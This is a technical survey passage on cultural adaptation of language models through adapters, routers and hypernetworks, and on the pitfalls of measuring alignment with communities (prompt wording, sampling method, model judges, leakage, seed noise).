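If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The other six experts get a weight of zero. The output of the adapted matrix is

$$h' = W_0 h + \sum_{i=1}^{8} g_i B_i A_i h$$

During training, only the two experts that the router chooses for a token receive a gradient from it. If the router sends Thai Buddhists and Swedish atheists to different experts, an update for one group doesn't change the other group's experts. An extra term in the loss penalises the router for overusing a few experts, which would leave the rest untrained.

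Respondents from 65 countries share eight experts, which the router allocates. Because no expert belongs to a particular community, an operator cannot delete Jordan's contribution or let a Jordanian association approve it. Separate adapters for each community would allow both.

### How CuMA compares with other methods

For their main test, Sun and colleagues drew 500,000 examples from WorldValuesBench, a dataset of individual World Values Survey answers. Each prompt gives a respondent's age, gender, country, education, marital status, religion, ethnicity and employment, and the model must predict that person's answer. Distances in the table are Wasserstein distances from people's answers (lower is better). The last column is for profiles that the team left out of training.

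| Method | Parameters trained | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B distance | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy, unseen profiles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 32.4 | 0.397 | 31.7 | – |
| Persona prompt | 0 | 37.1 | 0.311 | 34.9 | – |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.37% | 34.3 | 0.254 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
| P-tuning v2 | 0.94% | 43.8 | 0.247 | 45.0 | 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.3 | 0.221 | 45.5 | – |
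| MixLoRA | 3.01% | 45.2 | 0.244 | 43.5 | 35.8 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 46.5 | 0.235 | 45.4 | 36.2 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 48.9 | 0.190 | 49.0 | – |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.5 | 0.187 | 50.6 | 48.1 |

MixLoRA and HydraLoRA also route tokens to several LoRA modules, but their routers use only the text's representation, with no separate profile vector. CuMA beat both, and beat full fine-tuning by about five points on each base model.

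The LoRA result looks too low. On Llama, LoRA scored below a persona prompt, which requires no training, and nine points below P-tuning v2, another small module trained on the same pooled data. Full CuMA trains eleven times as many parameters as the LoRA baseline, but this does not explain most of its lead. The small version of CuMA still led by 14.6 points on Llama, although its eight rank-8 experts have exactly as many weights as one rank-64 adapter. The rest of the small version's trainable parameters (1.53% in total) are in the router, which is three times as large as the experts combined.

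The training settings are more suspicious. The appendix lists one learning rate for Llama, 0.000005, and one for Qwen, 0.00002, with no separate rates for the baselines. These are ordinary rates for full fine-tuning, but LoRA usually needs about ten times as much, and Haller and colleagues used 0.0003. LoRA did better on Qwen, where the rate was four times higher. The parameter count is also consistent with adapters on only the query and value matrices, which is a weak placement. But a low rate and that placement would have held back CuMA's own experts too, and the runs were long, at about 14,000 updates per pass. A LoRA baseline with a tuned learning rate and adapters on all seven matrices would probably close part of the gap, but these results don't show how much.

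The reported figures also have smaller problems. On Community Alignment, LoRA's scores for the two base models are identical to two decimal places, and so are DoRA's, which suggests a copying error. CuMA's overall distance on Qwen is 0.188, lower than its distance for any of the nine cultural regions (0.197 to 0.281). A weighted average of the regional distances can't be lower than all of them, so the team must have computed the overall and regional figures differently. Sun and colleagues described CuMA's performance as state of the art in an earlier version of the paper, but as competitive in the version published in July 2026.

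On unseen profiles, CuMA lost only 2.5 points, while the other methods lost between 7.7 and 14.5. An unseen profile here is a new combination of age, gender, education and similar attributes within a country that was in the training data. This is a mild test, so the other methods' large losses are surprising. P-tuning v2 fell below the untrained model, so overfitting or poor settings may explain part of CuMA's lead here as well.

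CuMA also did well at writing replies for participants in PRISM and Community Alignment. GPT-4o preferred its replies to those of the base model, Qwen3-8B, in 77% of comparisons on PRISM and 78% on Community Alignment. GPT-4o also supplied the training reward, so this test favours any model that learned to produce replies GPT-4o rates highly. On 100 examples, five researchers preferred CuMA's reply 74% of the time, compared with 68% for MixLoRA's and HydraLoRA's.

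CuMA's extra components slow the model down. On one GPU, the small version of CuMA took 125 milliseconds to produce its first token and then generated 35 tokens a second. Plain LoRA took 46 milliseconds and generated 44 tokens a second.

### What the router contributes

Sun and colleagues removed parts of CuMA one at a time, using Qwen3-8B.

| Version of CuMA | Accuracy (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
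| Complete | 50.6 | 0.188 |
| All eight experts active for every token | 48.1 | 0.227 |
| Router does not receive the profile | 47.1 | 0.197 |
| Router does not receive the profile, no balancing term | 45.3 | 0.266 |
| Router receives only the profile, and the prompt leaves it out | 44.3 | 0.306 |
| No routing and no profile in the prompt | 32.2 | 0.352 |

Giving the profile to the router added 3.6 points of accuracy and hardly changed the distance. Without the profile, CuMA still beat the LoRA baseline by seven points, so about two thirds of its lead does not come from routing by profile, the idea that sets it apart from MixLoRA and HydraLoRA. The balancing term, a standard part of such systems, had a much larger effect on the distance.

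For the fifth row, the team made two changes at once, removing the text from the router's input and the profile from the prompt. Accuracy was still 12 points higher than with no profile anywhere, which shows that a profile can work through the router alone.

The router treats value questions differently from questions with one right answer. When people with different profiles asked the same school maths problem, 76% of the active experts were the same. On survey questions the figure was 18%, compared with an average of 25% if each pair of experts were chosen at random from the eight. Countries with similar active experts also formed clusters that resemble the regions on political scientists' map of values. This resemblance is less surprising given that the frozen embedding model already encoded which countries and religions go together.

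### Does a shared set of weights average cultures away?

Sun and colleagues motivate CuMA with a problem they call mean collapse. They argue that a model with one shared set of weights, trained on data from cultures that disagree, converges to an average that represents none of them.

Their proof treats the answers of two groups as two bell curves with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which make up shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of the data. The model is a single bell curve. Minimising the KL divergence from the data places its centre at

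$$\mu^* = \pi_1\mu_1 + \pi_2\mu_2$$

If the groups are equal in size and each curve has a standard deviation of 1, answers at this midpoint are about $2e^{-\delta^2/8}$ times as common as answers at either centre, where δ is the distance between the centres. When the centres are six standard deviations apart, that is only about 2%. The model also has to spread its predictions to cover both groups, which makes them vague as well as wrong.

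All of this is correct for a single bell curve, but a language model gives each answer option its own probability, so its distribution can have several peaks. Suppose half of all respondents choose 1 on a four-point scale and half choose 4. The best single bell curve is centred on 2.5, which nobody chose. A language model trained on the same individual answers reaches its lowest loss by giving 1 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, and 2 and 3 a probability of zero.

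A shared model can do even better if the prompt contains the profile, because it can then answer 1 for one group and 4 for the other. The survey prompts in this study contain the profile, apparently for the baselines too. SubPOP used one rank-8 adapter for 22 American groups, which worked because each prompt named the group.

The proof also assumes that cultures are extremely far apart. The squared distance between two groups, measured in units of their own spread, must be much larger than the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for both base models. Real populations overlap much more than this, as Wightman and colleagues' European data showed.

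Sun and colleagues cite entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, as evidence of collapse. The models with shared weights averaged about 1.38 and CuMA averaged 1.17, which they interpret as a sign of more decisive alignment. But lower entropy isn't necessarily better when people disagree. A group split 60/40 has an entropy of 0.67, while a model that always gives the majority answer has an entropy of zero. The right target is the entropy of real respondents with the same profile, which may be above or below 1.17.

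Entropy cannot detect averaging. A model split evenly between options 1 and 4 has the same entropy as one split evenly between options 2 and 3, but only the second has moved to the middle. A direct test would compare the probability the model gives the middle options with the share of people who chose them. Sharper answers can also reduce diversity, since *Aligned but Flattened* reports a trade-off between alignment and diversity in models fine-tuned on survey data from 14 countries.

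The distance is better evidence for CuMA because it compares the model with people. On Llama, it was 0.187 with CuMA and 0.221 with full fine-tuning. But CuMA with all eight experts active, which Sun and colleagues describe as effectively a model with shared weights, still scored 48.1%, more than full fine-tuning. Using only two experts raises the score by a few points, and there is no sign that sharing weights makes a model collapse.

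### Generating an adapter from a description

The fourth design needs no training data from a new community. Abdalla, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, train one LoRA adapter for all cultures, along with a small network that adjusts it to a written description. Such a network is called a hypernetwork because its output sets the parameters of another network. In the notation used for LoRA above, the adapted matrix is

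$$W' = W + B\,\text{diag}(z)\,A, \qquad z = H(c, \text{layer}, \text{matrix type})$$

An embedding model turns the description into the vector c, and the hypernetwork H turns c into a vector z of r numbers. Each number scales one of the adapter's r directions. All cultures share A and B, so the description can strengthen, weaken or reverse a direction but cannot add one.

The system adapts two matrices in each of Mistral-7B's 32 layers at rank 8, so it represents each culture with 32 × 2 × 8 = 512 numbers. It has 4.2 million trained parameters in total. An earlier method, Text-to-LoRA, generates both low-rank matrices in full and needs 55 million at the same rank.

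The training data came from Reddit forums for 14 countries, and a separate model used forums for five regions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the descriptions from samples of the posts, and the team added commands such as "Write like a German". The table gives accuracy on the CulturalBench knowledge test. In the easy version, the model chooses from four options per question, and in the hard version it judges whether each option is true or false.

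| Method | Training countries, easy | Training countries, hard | New countries, easy | New countries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.6 | 35.0 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Role-play prompt | 64.3 | 32.8 | 63.9 | 29.6 |
| One adapter for all countries | 66.2 | 28.3 | 64.9 | 29.1 |
| One adapter per country | 67.6 | 31.8 | – | – |
| Text-to-LoRA | 65.9 | 34.4 | 63.6 | 32.1 |
| Zhyper | 70.2 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 36.3 |

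Zhyper had the best score in every column, but the description did not improve the scores for countries in the training data. A version that received only a code for each country scored 70.3 and 40.6. The description helps when the country is new, because the network can use it to place Jordan, for example, near Egypt and Turkey.

That convenience is also dangerous, because anyone can write two sentences about a community and get an adapter for it without any member having contributed or agreed. Abdalla and colleagues say that their descriptions include stereotypical traits. They also warn that Reddit users may not reflect the wider population and that the unfiltered posts may contain harmful content. Members can at least read the description, but they cannot see how the network uses it.

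### Do cultures interfere with each other?

Two groups interfere when their training data push the same weights in opposite directions. If 90% of one group and 10% of another answer yes, and nothing in the prompt identifies the group, a shared adapter can do no better than to give yes a 50% probability for both. If the prompt identifies the group, the adapter can learn each group's answers, provided it has enough capacity and training finds the solution.

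*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both separate and shared adapters for ten languages. The goal was for models to prefer local foods, names and places when the text refers to a culture, and to have no preference when it doesn't. After "A representative Korean dessert drink", the model should rank the rice drink sikhye above espresso, but after "Alone at home, drinking" it should rank them about equally. The study trained rank-16 adapters, first one per language and then a single one on the pooled data.

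| Llama-3.1-8B | Western item preferred, local context (target 0%) | Western item preferred, neutral context (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Ten separate adapters | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| One pooled adapter | 17.2 | 56.2 |

The pooled adapter kept 91% of the improvement in local contexts but overshot in neutral ones. Part of the overshoot came from the loss weights. The team had adjusted them for some languages, and separate adapters without that adjustment scored 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points may come from interference. Telling the model about the culture in the prompt instead made almost no difference in local contexts (36.2).

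Lee and colleagues also tried to keep their two training goals from conflicting. When the gradients for local and neutral contexts pointed in opposing directions, they removed part of the conflict before each update. A plain weighted sum worked just as well, so conflicting gradients are not necessarily harmful. Their test favours pooling, though, because each culture's text is in its own language, which the adapter can use to identify the culture.

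CultureManager gives interference as a main reason for using separate adapters, but its own comparisons are mixed. With survey answers as training data, pooling all five cultures beat training on one culture in 13 of 30 comparisons, which covered two versions of the data and 15 test sets. Pooling hurt more with the paper's task-specific examples, but in that case it mixed tasks as well as cultures. The Chinese examples were about spam and gender bias, and the Arabic ones were about hate speech and offensive language.

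In the Zhyper study, separate adapters beat a pooled one by 1.4 points on the easy questions and 3.5 on the hard ones, but in earlier work, Adilazuarda and colleagues and CultureRL both got better scores by pooling countries. Interference between communities therefore seems to be small when the input makes the culture clear, and a community with little data can gain more from its neighbours' data than it loses to interference. The better reason to use separate adapters is that each community can control its own.

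### Who assigns a user to a group

All of these systems need a way to select which group's preferences apply to a question. The user can declare a profile, the system can infer one, or the user can choose a perspective without saying who they are.

CuMA relies on declared profiles. Its survey prompts include religion and ethnicity, which European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. An operator who stores this information creates a record that could harm people if it leaked. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be incomplete, inaccurate or unavailable for privacy reasons, and they suggest future work on inferring them. That would not solve the privacy problem, because the system would still be inferring someone's religion without asking them.

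Inferring which community's norms to apply is easier to defend when the system classifies a text than when it serves a person. The "OK" hand sign is harmless in the United States and rude in Turkey, so a moderator reviewing a Turkish post needs Turkish norms, whoever wrote it. In a chatbot, the same router would give a Turkish speaker born in Berlin the adapter for Turkey. Zhang and colleagues write that their method introduces no additional ethical risks, noting that their data are public. They overlook the risk that the router can assign users to the wrong community without their ever learning that they were assigned to one.

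Even a correct profile is a weak guide to what an individual thinks. With eight attributes, CuMA still chose the wrong answer for about half of the survey responses. An assistant that assumes a devout Egyptian wants religious advice about a divorce will often be wrong, and people will recognise the mistake as stereotyping. The base model's Western lean is a good reason to offer adapters, but not to apply them without asking.

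Letting users choose avoids most of these problems. In OpinionGPT, users didn't have to reveal anything about themselves, and a liberal could ask what conservatives would say. Haller and colleagues built it to make bias visible, and they warn that an answer from "Americans" comes from Americans who post on one particular forum. Users could also pick only the voice that agrees with them or use an adapter to produce propaganda. Because of the potential for such misuse, the team decided to give researchers access through a protected interface instead of releasing the model. Feng and colleagues warn that a hateful fringe group could train its own community model, and they leave it to whoever runs the system to keep such models out.

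The safest design for a general chatbot is to start with the base model, offer the adapters by name, and show which one is active. A user can then switch the adapter off, which is impossible when a router selects it without the user's knowledge.

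## How closeness to a community is measured, and where the measures fail

Researchers measure how close an adapted model is to a community in four main ways: whether its answer matches the community's most common answer (mode match), how accurately it predicts individual respondents' answers, how far its distribution of answers is from the community's, and which written replies a judge chooses. These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders, and the results also depend on how the researcher asks the questions.

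### What each number measures

Mode match is the share of questions on which the model's top answer matches the group's most common answer. It suits an assistant that takes one stance per conversation, but it doesn't account for minority answers and gives no credit for a near miss. It is also unreliable when few people answered, so Zhao and colleagues, in their work on sycophancy, score only questions that more than 30 group members answered. A softer version gives partial credit. On a four-point scale, an answer one step from the most common one scores 0.67.

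Accuracy on individual respondents is the share of people whose answer the model predicts correctly from their profile. If 40% of the people with a given profile choose the most common answer, no model given only the profile can score above 40% on average for that group. A model reaches that ceiling by always giving the most common answer, so a model that reproduces the group's disagreements scores lower.

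Normalised Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions on an ordered scale. For K options,

$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_M(k) - F_H(k)\right|$$

where F(k) is the share of answers up to and including option k, for the model (M) or the people (H). Zero is a perfect match, and 1 means that all the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all the people's at the other. Czolgowski and Iyasele prefer it to KL divergence because moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" costs less than moving it to "strongly disagree". Many studies report $1-\hat{W}$ instead and call it an alignment score. For options without an order, such as political parties, researchers often use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

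Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a group choose options 1 to 4, respectively. Model A always chooses option 4, model B chooses the four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and model C picks at random.

| | Answers 1 to 4 (%) | Matches the mode | Accuracy on individuals | Normalised Wasserstein | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the group | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Yes | 30% | 0 | 0 |
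| Model A | 0, 0, 0, 100 | Yes | 40% | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 40, 30, 20, 10 | No | 20% | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 25, 25, 25, 25 | No single top answer | 25% | 0.167 | 0.2 |

The group's cumulative shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Model A's are 0, 0 and 0, so the differences add up to 1. Model B's are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the differences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 also add up to 1. Dividing by three gives both models a distance of 0.333, even though model A's average answer is one step too high and model B's is one step too low. Model A scores better on mode match and individual accuracy, while model B scores better on total variation. Model C has learned nothing about the group, yet it scores better than both on either distance. A distance therefore means little unless the score for random answers is reported with it.

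These three measures need fixed answer options. For free text, researchers mostly use a pairwise win rate. A judge, usually another language model, reads a description of the community and two models' replies to the same request, then picks the reply that fits the community better. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins. Because the measure is relative, a model can win 90% of its comparisons and still sound nothing like the community.

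### Wording, order and format

A survey score should not depend on the layout of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether it does, using five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 questions with four-point answers. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. The effect of these changes was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

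The choice of scale can also create a preference. Earlier research found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a four-point scale that forced the model to choose. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries.

Even with automatically optimised prompts meant to steer the models towards each country, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because each model gave single answers from the scale, while the national figures were presumably averages, which lie closer to the middle and to each other.

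Later work supports the finding on individual answers. In the map study by Nguyen and Ahmad, 25 of 29 rewordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer this question and the one on abortion under all 30 prompts. Refusals are a problem because they cluster on the questions that best separate cultures, and omitting them without saying so makes a model look more consistent than it is.

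Averages over many questions can be steadier than answers to single questions. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, reversed its answer options and found a correlation of 0.93 between the models' average scores in the two orders, and 0.73 when the models answered in free text. Shifts in opposite directions on different questions can cancel in the average, so a ranking of models may stay the same when the order changes even if the models' answers to single questions do not.

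The problem is worse for adapters, because training can teach the position of an answer instead of its content. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained LoRA adapters on mixtures of two groups' majority answers, such as those of Democrats and Republicans. The training examples gave the answer as a number, with the options always in the same order. When the test used that order, training on a larger share of Democratic answers made the model match Democrats' answers more often. When the team reversed the options at test time, the effect in most cases reversed too. The adapters had apparently learned to answer "1" or "4" to these questions, whatever the number stood for.

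Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the measured effect, more so after preference training or reinforcement learning than after SFT alone. An adapter tested only in its training format can therefore seem to have learned a community's views when it has learned a list of numbers. Shuffling the options during training and testing guards against this.

### Probabilities, samples and stated percentages

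Researchers must also choose how to obtain a distribution of answers from a model. They can read the probabilities of the answer letters, sample an answer many times, or ask the model to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. If the reply is a single letter and the sampling temperature is 1, the first two methods estimate the same distribution. Otherwise they can differ. For example, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that a model may begin its reply with words such as "My answer is". The probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position may then not match the answer the model goes on to write.

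*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods on political and cultural surveys and on a new set of ratings of 235 books. The methods were reading the model's probabilities for the answer letters, asking it for percentages, and having it write 30 simulated answers in one reply. The table gives the average total variation between each method's results and the real groups' answers (lower is better).

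| Model | Letter probabilities | Thirty answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363, and all three models looked worse than that by one method and better by another. On the American surveys and books, human annotators who guessed the groups' answers scored 0.250, and GPT-4's stated percentages did better, at 0.204. Meister and colleagues find GPT-4's lead unimpressive because people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think.

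Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied why sampling performs poorly. They gave GPT-4o a persona and a survey question, repeated each request 50 times, and got the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs. Pooling the answers of 100 personas gave a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey, while asking the model once for the percentages gave 0.22. In all three model families they compared, the instruction-tuned version sampled from a given distribution less accurately than the version with only pretraining.

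The percentages a model states for a group reflect the information it has about that group, which may differ from how it answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to simulate the populations of 66 countries and territories. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest letter probability. The stated distributions had better alignment scores (0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80) because their spread was more realistic, but the top answers from the two methods were about equally close to the real ones. They propose a weighted average of the two distributions, which keeps most of the realistic spread and agrees with the model's actual top answer 95.6% of the time. The average may be useful for forecasting a survey, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

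The right method depends on how the model will be used. Asking a model to state percentages suits a tool that reports what a community thinks, though the model may reproduce memorised results from published surveys. For a chatbot, the evaluation should sample replies as users would receive them, because users never see the percentages.

Sampling settings can reverse a conclusion about how close a model is to a community. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared a Mistral model with Americans on 143 World Values Survey questions, having it reason before answering. With random sampling, the mean squared difference was 0.022, within the range found between Western countries. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, it was 0.188. The largest difference between any two countries in the study, Germany and Iran, was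 0.069. Libovický recommends drawing dozens of samples per question.

### Correct answers in the wrong combinations

All the distances above treat each question separately. Suppose half of a community wants religion to have more influence in public life, and the same half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. A model that answers yes to each question half the time, independently, matches both distributions perfectly. But half of its simulated people hold one of these views without the other, which nobody in the community does.

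Libovický tests for this by running the whole questionnaire many times and comparing the correlations between the model's answers with those between real respondents' answers. The Mistral setup that came closest to Americans on individual questions was 1.62 away from them on this measure, while pairs of countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. Its answers were too strongly correlated with one another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise found that none of the adaptation methods it tested preserved the structure of real respondents' answers. This failure matters most for simulating people, and much less for an assistant that answers one question at a time.

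### Some groups are easier to match

A group's score also depends on how much its members agree. Suppose one group splits 90/10 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 60/40. A model that always gives the majority answer has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the first group and 0.4 from the second. For a model that answers 50/50, the distances are 0.4 and 0.1. Instruction-tuned models tend to give one answer nearly every time, which makes it easier for them to match groups whose members mostly agree.

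Both effects appear in real data. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) found that sampled answers from GPT-3.5 matched people better than its directly stated distributions did, mainly because of items on which all the human annotators agreed. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found the reverse for models with balanced answers, which consistently seemed closest to the groups whose members disagreed most. In *Speak vs. Know*, one model's stated percentages were closer to Mongolia's answers than to those of all but one of the 66 countries and territories, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's and Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

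Closeness scores can also mislead when a model places every country near the average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) covered 20 countries and found that the models placed all of them close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension. A country whose real values are near the middle will then look well represented even if the model cannot tell it from any other.

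One control, used by Sorensen and colleagues, is to shuffle the model's probabilities among the answer options and measure the distance again. If the score hardly changes, the match came from how evenly the probabilities were spread, not from which answers received them.

The other control compares an adapter's answers with those of other groups. Zhao and colleagues used questions on which the groups' most common answers differ, and measured how often an adapter chose its own group's answer and how often it chose another group's. The base model scored 29.1% on both measures. With DPO adapters, the own-group figure rose to 40.6% and the other-group figure fell to 28.0%. If training had only made the model favour generally popular answers, both figures would have risen.

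### Model judges and their leanings

A model judge's scores may track human ratings in one community but not in another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had representatives of five African communities rate AI-generated illustrated stories about their cultures, then had five models, including GPT-5.5, score the same stories. The models' scores correlated with the representatives' at 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories and 0.67 to 0.80 for Hausa stories. For AmaXhosa stories, no model's scores correlated with the representatives' at a statistically significant level after correction for multiple tests.

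Some model judges are biased in a particular direction. *Jury Duty* (2026) tested judges that see images as well as text and found that their average ratings were in line with those from the United States. *JuICE* (2026) cites evidence that judges often default to middling scores in languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a finding that judges agree less with people when a reply contains culturally specific nuances. A cultural adapter is usually meant to improve how a model handles those nuances.

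Systematic bias in a judge does more damage than random error. If a judge agrees with community members on 80% of comparisons and its mistakes are random, a true win rate of 70% will appear as 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Such mistakes shrink the lead but cannot reverse it, whereas a judge that prefers Western-sounding replies can make the worse adapter win. Judges also favour replies in certain positions, longer replies and their own writing, so evaluators should at least show each pair in both orders and use a judge unrelated to the models being compared.

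### CommunityBench

Lin and Wei's CommunityBench shows how far these measures can diverge on one set of models. It has 12,149 test items from Reddit, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each forum from its most popular posts and comments. The benchmark has four tasks:

- In preference identification, the model reads the profile and a post and picks the comment that the community liked best, usually from four.
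- In distribution prediction, it estimates how the community's approval is divided among the comments.
- In community identification, it sees the comments and their shares of approval and picks the matching forum from several profiles.
- In community-consistent generation, it writes a reply in the community's manner, and three model judges vote on pairs of replies.

The study tested 17 models without training them. The divergence in the table is Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, and lower values are better. The generation column uses Elo, a rating system from chess that converts wins and losses into scores on a single scale.

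| Model | Preferred comment (%) | Distribution: divergence | Distribution: top comment (%) | Community identified (%) | Generation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 0.246 | 26.1 | 47.4 | −166 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 0.160 | 30.3 | 58.7 | −263 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 0.131 | 32.3 | 84.3 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3 | 0.136 | 33.5 | 82.3 | 206 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3 | 0.114 | 34.5 | 82.2 | 479 |
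| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 0.113 | 9.6 | 29.2 | 812 |

The models did poorly at picking the preferred comment. The best, DeepSeek-V3, picked it 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four comments. Larger models generally did better, though Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best divergence score of all 17 models but identified the top comment only 9.6% of the time, well below chance. This is likely because it often gave several comments the same probability. Approval on Reddit is spread fairly evenly in this dataset, so predicting similar probabilities for all comments scores well on divergence, but a tie for top comment may count as wrong. DeepSeek-R1's rank also varied by task, as it was the best at writing and the worst at identifying communities.

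A model can score high on community identification while hardly using the community's preferences. When Lin and Wei removed the approval shares, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. The models mostly recognised forums from the topic and wording of the posts, which they may also have seen in pretraining.

The approval shares are estimates. The study infers a comment's hidden vote counts from the ratio of upvotes to all votes on the post above it. That ratio is unreliable when an unpopular comment appears under a popular post.

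The writing test has a similar gap. It measures whether a reply fits GPT-4o's profile, but nobody from the forums confirmed that the profile was right. The majority vote of the three judges agreed with human annotators on 97% of the wins and 90% of the ties. But the annotators were three hired English speakers familiar with internet culture, not members of the forums, and they compared the replies with the same profile the judges used. GPT-4o was also one of the judges and one of the models being tested.

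### Evaluation by community members

Community members can take part in an evaluation by choosing what to test, writing the questions or judging the replies. *Cultural Authenticity* took the first approach. It asked people in nine countries which aspects of their culture matter most to them, then measured how much weight Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave each aspect when describing the country. This can reveal when a model gets its facts right but writes mostly about food and festivals, while people care more about family or religion. However, Gemini, one of the models tested, generated the 85 prompt templates, so a model still had some influence over what the test covered.

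Native speakers wrote the questions for Afri-MCQA, and representatives of the communities judged the stories in *Toward Cultural Alignment*. *JuICE* collects more detailed judgments by having people mark the exact passages in a long reply that contain a cultural or linguistic error. Marked passages are more useful to a developer than a low overall score, because the developer can see which custom the model got wrong.

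Community members do not always agree, but a low agreement statistic can overstate their disagreement. The Xichangana representatives in the African study had low agreement, although they rated nearly all the stories as culturally inadequate and differed only on finer distinctions. When scores vary so little, small differences between raters can produce a low statistic even if the overall verdict is clear. Evaluators should therefore publish the ratings themselves, along with how they recruited the raters and which parts of the community the raters come from.

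### Leakage and data splits

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Survey data leak easily because they form a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, and a researcher can split this table into training and test sets in several ways.

| Kept out of training | What a good score shows | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | The adapter can predict new people's answers to familiar questions | The group's distribution on every question |
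| Questions | The adapter can infer views it has not seen | Paraphrases and near-duplicates |
| A whole survey | The result does not depend on one institute's wording and sampling | Questions that both institutes ask |
| Groups | The adapter can describe groups it was not trained on | Overlap with training groups |

Splitting the data by respondent is the weakest test for an adapter that predicts distributions. Suppose 1,200 people in a country answered a question, 60% said yes, and a researcher trains on 960 of them and tests on the other 240. The share who said yes will typically differ by only about 3.5 percentage points between the two sets. A lookup table of the training shares would therefore score almost perfectly, even though it contains no other information about the country.

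A split by question is better, provided all paraphrases of a question go into the same set. Zhao and colleagues divided their questions into 1,065 for training and 265 for testing before they rewrote or filtered any for a particular group, which kept rewritten training questions out of the test set. A test on paraphrases of training questions is still useful if the researcher labels it as such, since a developer may want to know whether an adapter can handle familiar questions in new words.

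Holding out a whole survey, as SubPOP did with the General Social Survey, also tests how well an adapter handles differences in sampling and question style. Splits by group need the most thought because groups overlap. If an adapter is trained on average answers from every US region, the training data already includes young people's answers within those averages, even if no example mentions age.

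The base model's pretraining data may include the test questions, and no split of the fine-tuning data can prevent that. Comparing the adapted model with its own base model helps, because both share the same pretraining. Test data can also leak through the choice of settings. If a researcher tries ten learning rates and reports the best test score, the test questions have influenced which adapter was selected, so the learning rate should be chosen on a separate validation set.

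### Noise from training

Two adapters trained on identical data can give different answers, because training starts from random values in the matrix A and takes the examples in random order. The random seed, the number that determines both, is therefore a source of error. Most studies train one adapter per group with one seed, so any difference between two groups combines the effect of the data with random variation between the runs.

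*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* is one of the few studies to measure how much results vary between training seeds. It repeated its training with three seeds and recorded how often each adapter sided with Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 0.023 to 0.042 for SFT, depending on the base model, and 0.012 to 0.023 when DPO followed SFT. It reached 0.076 for sequences that included reinforcement learning.

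If an adapter's score has a standard deviation of 0.04 across training runs, the difference between two adapters trained once each has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057. A gap between two groups would then have to exceed roughly 0.11 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Many reported differences between adapters are smaller than that. The noise will vary, however, with the measure and the amount of data.

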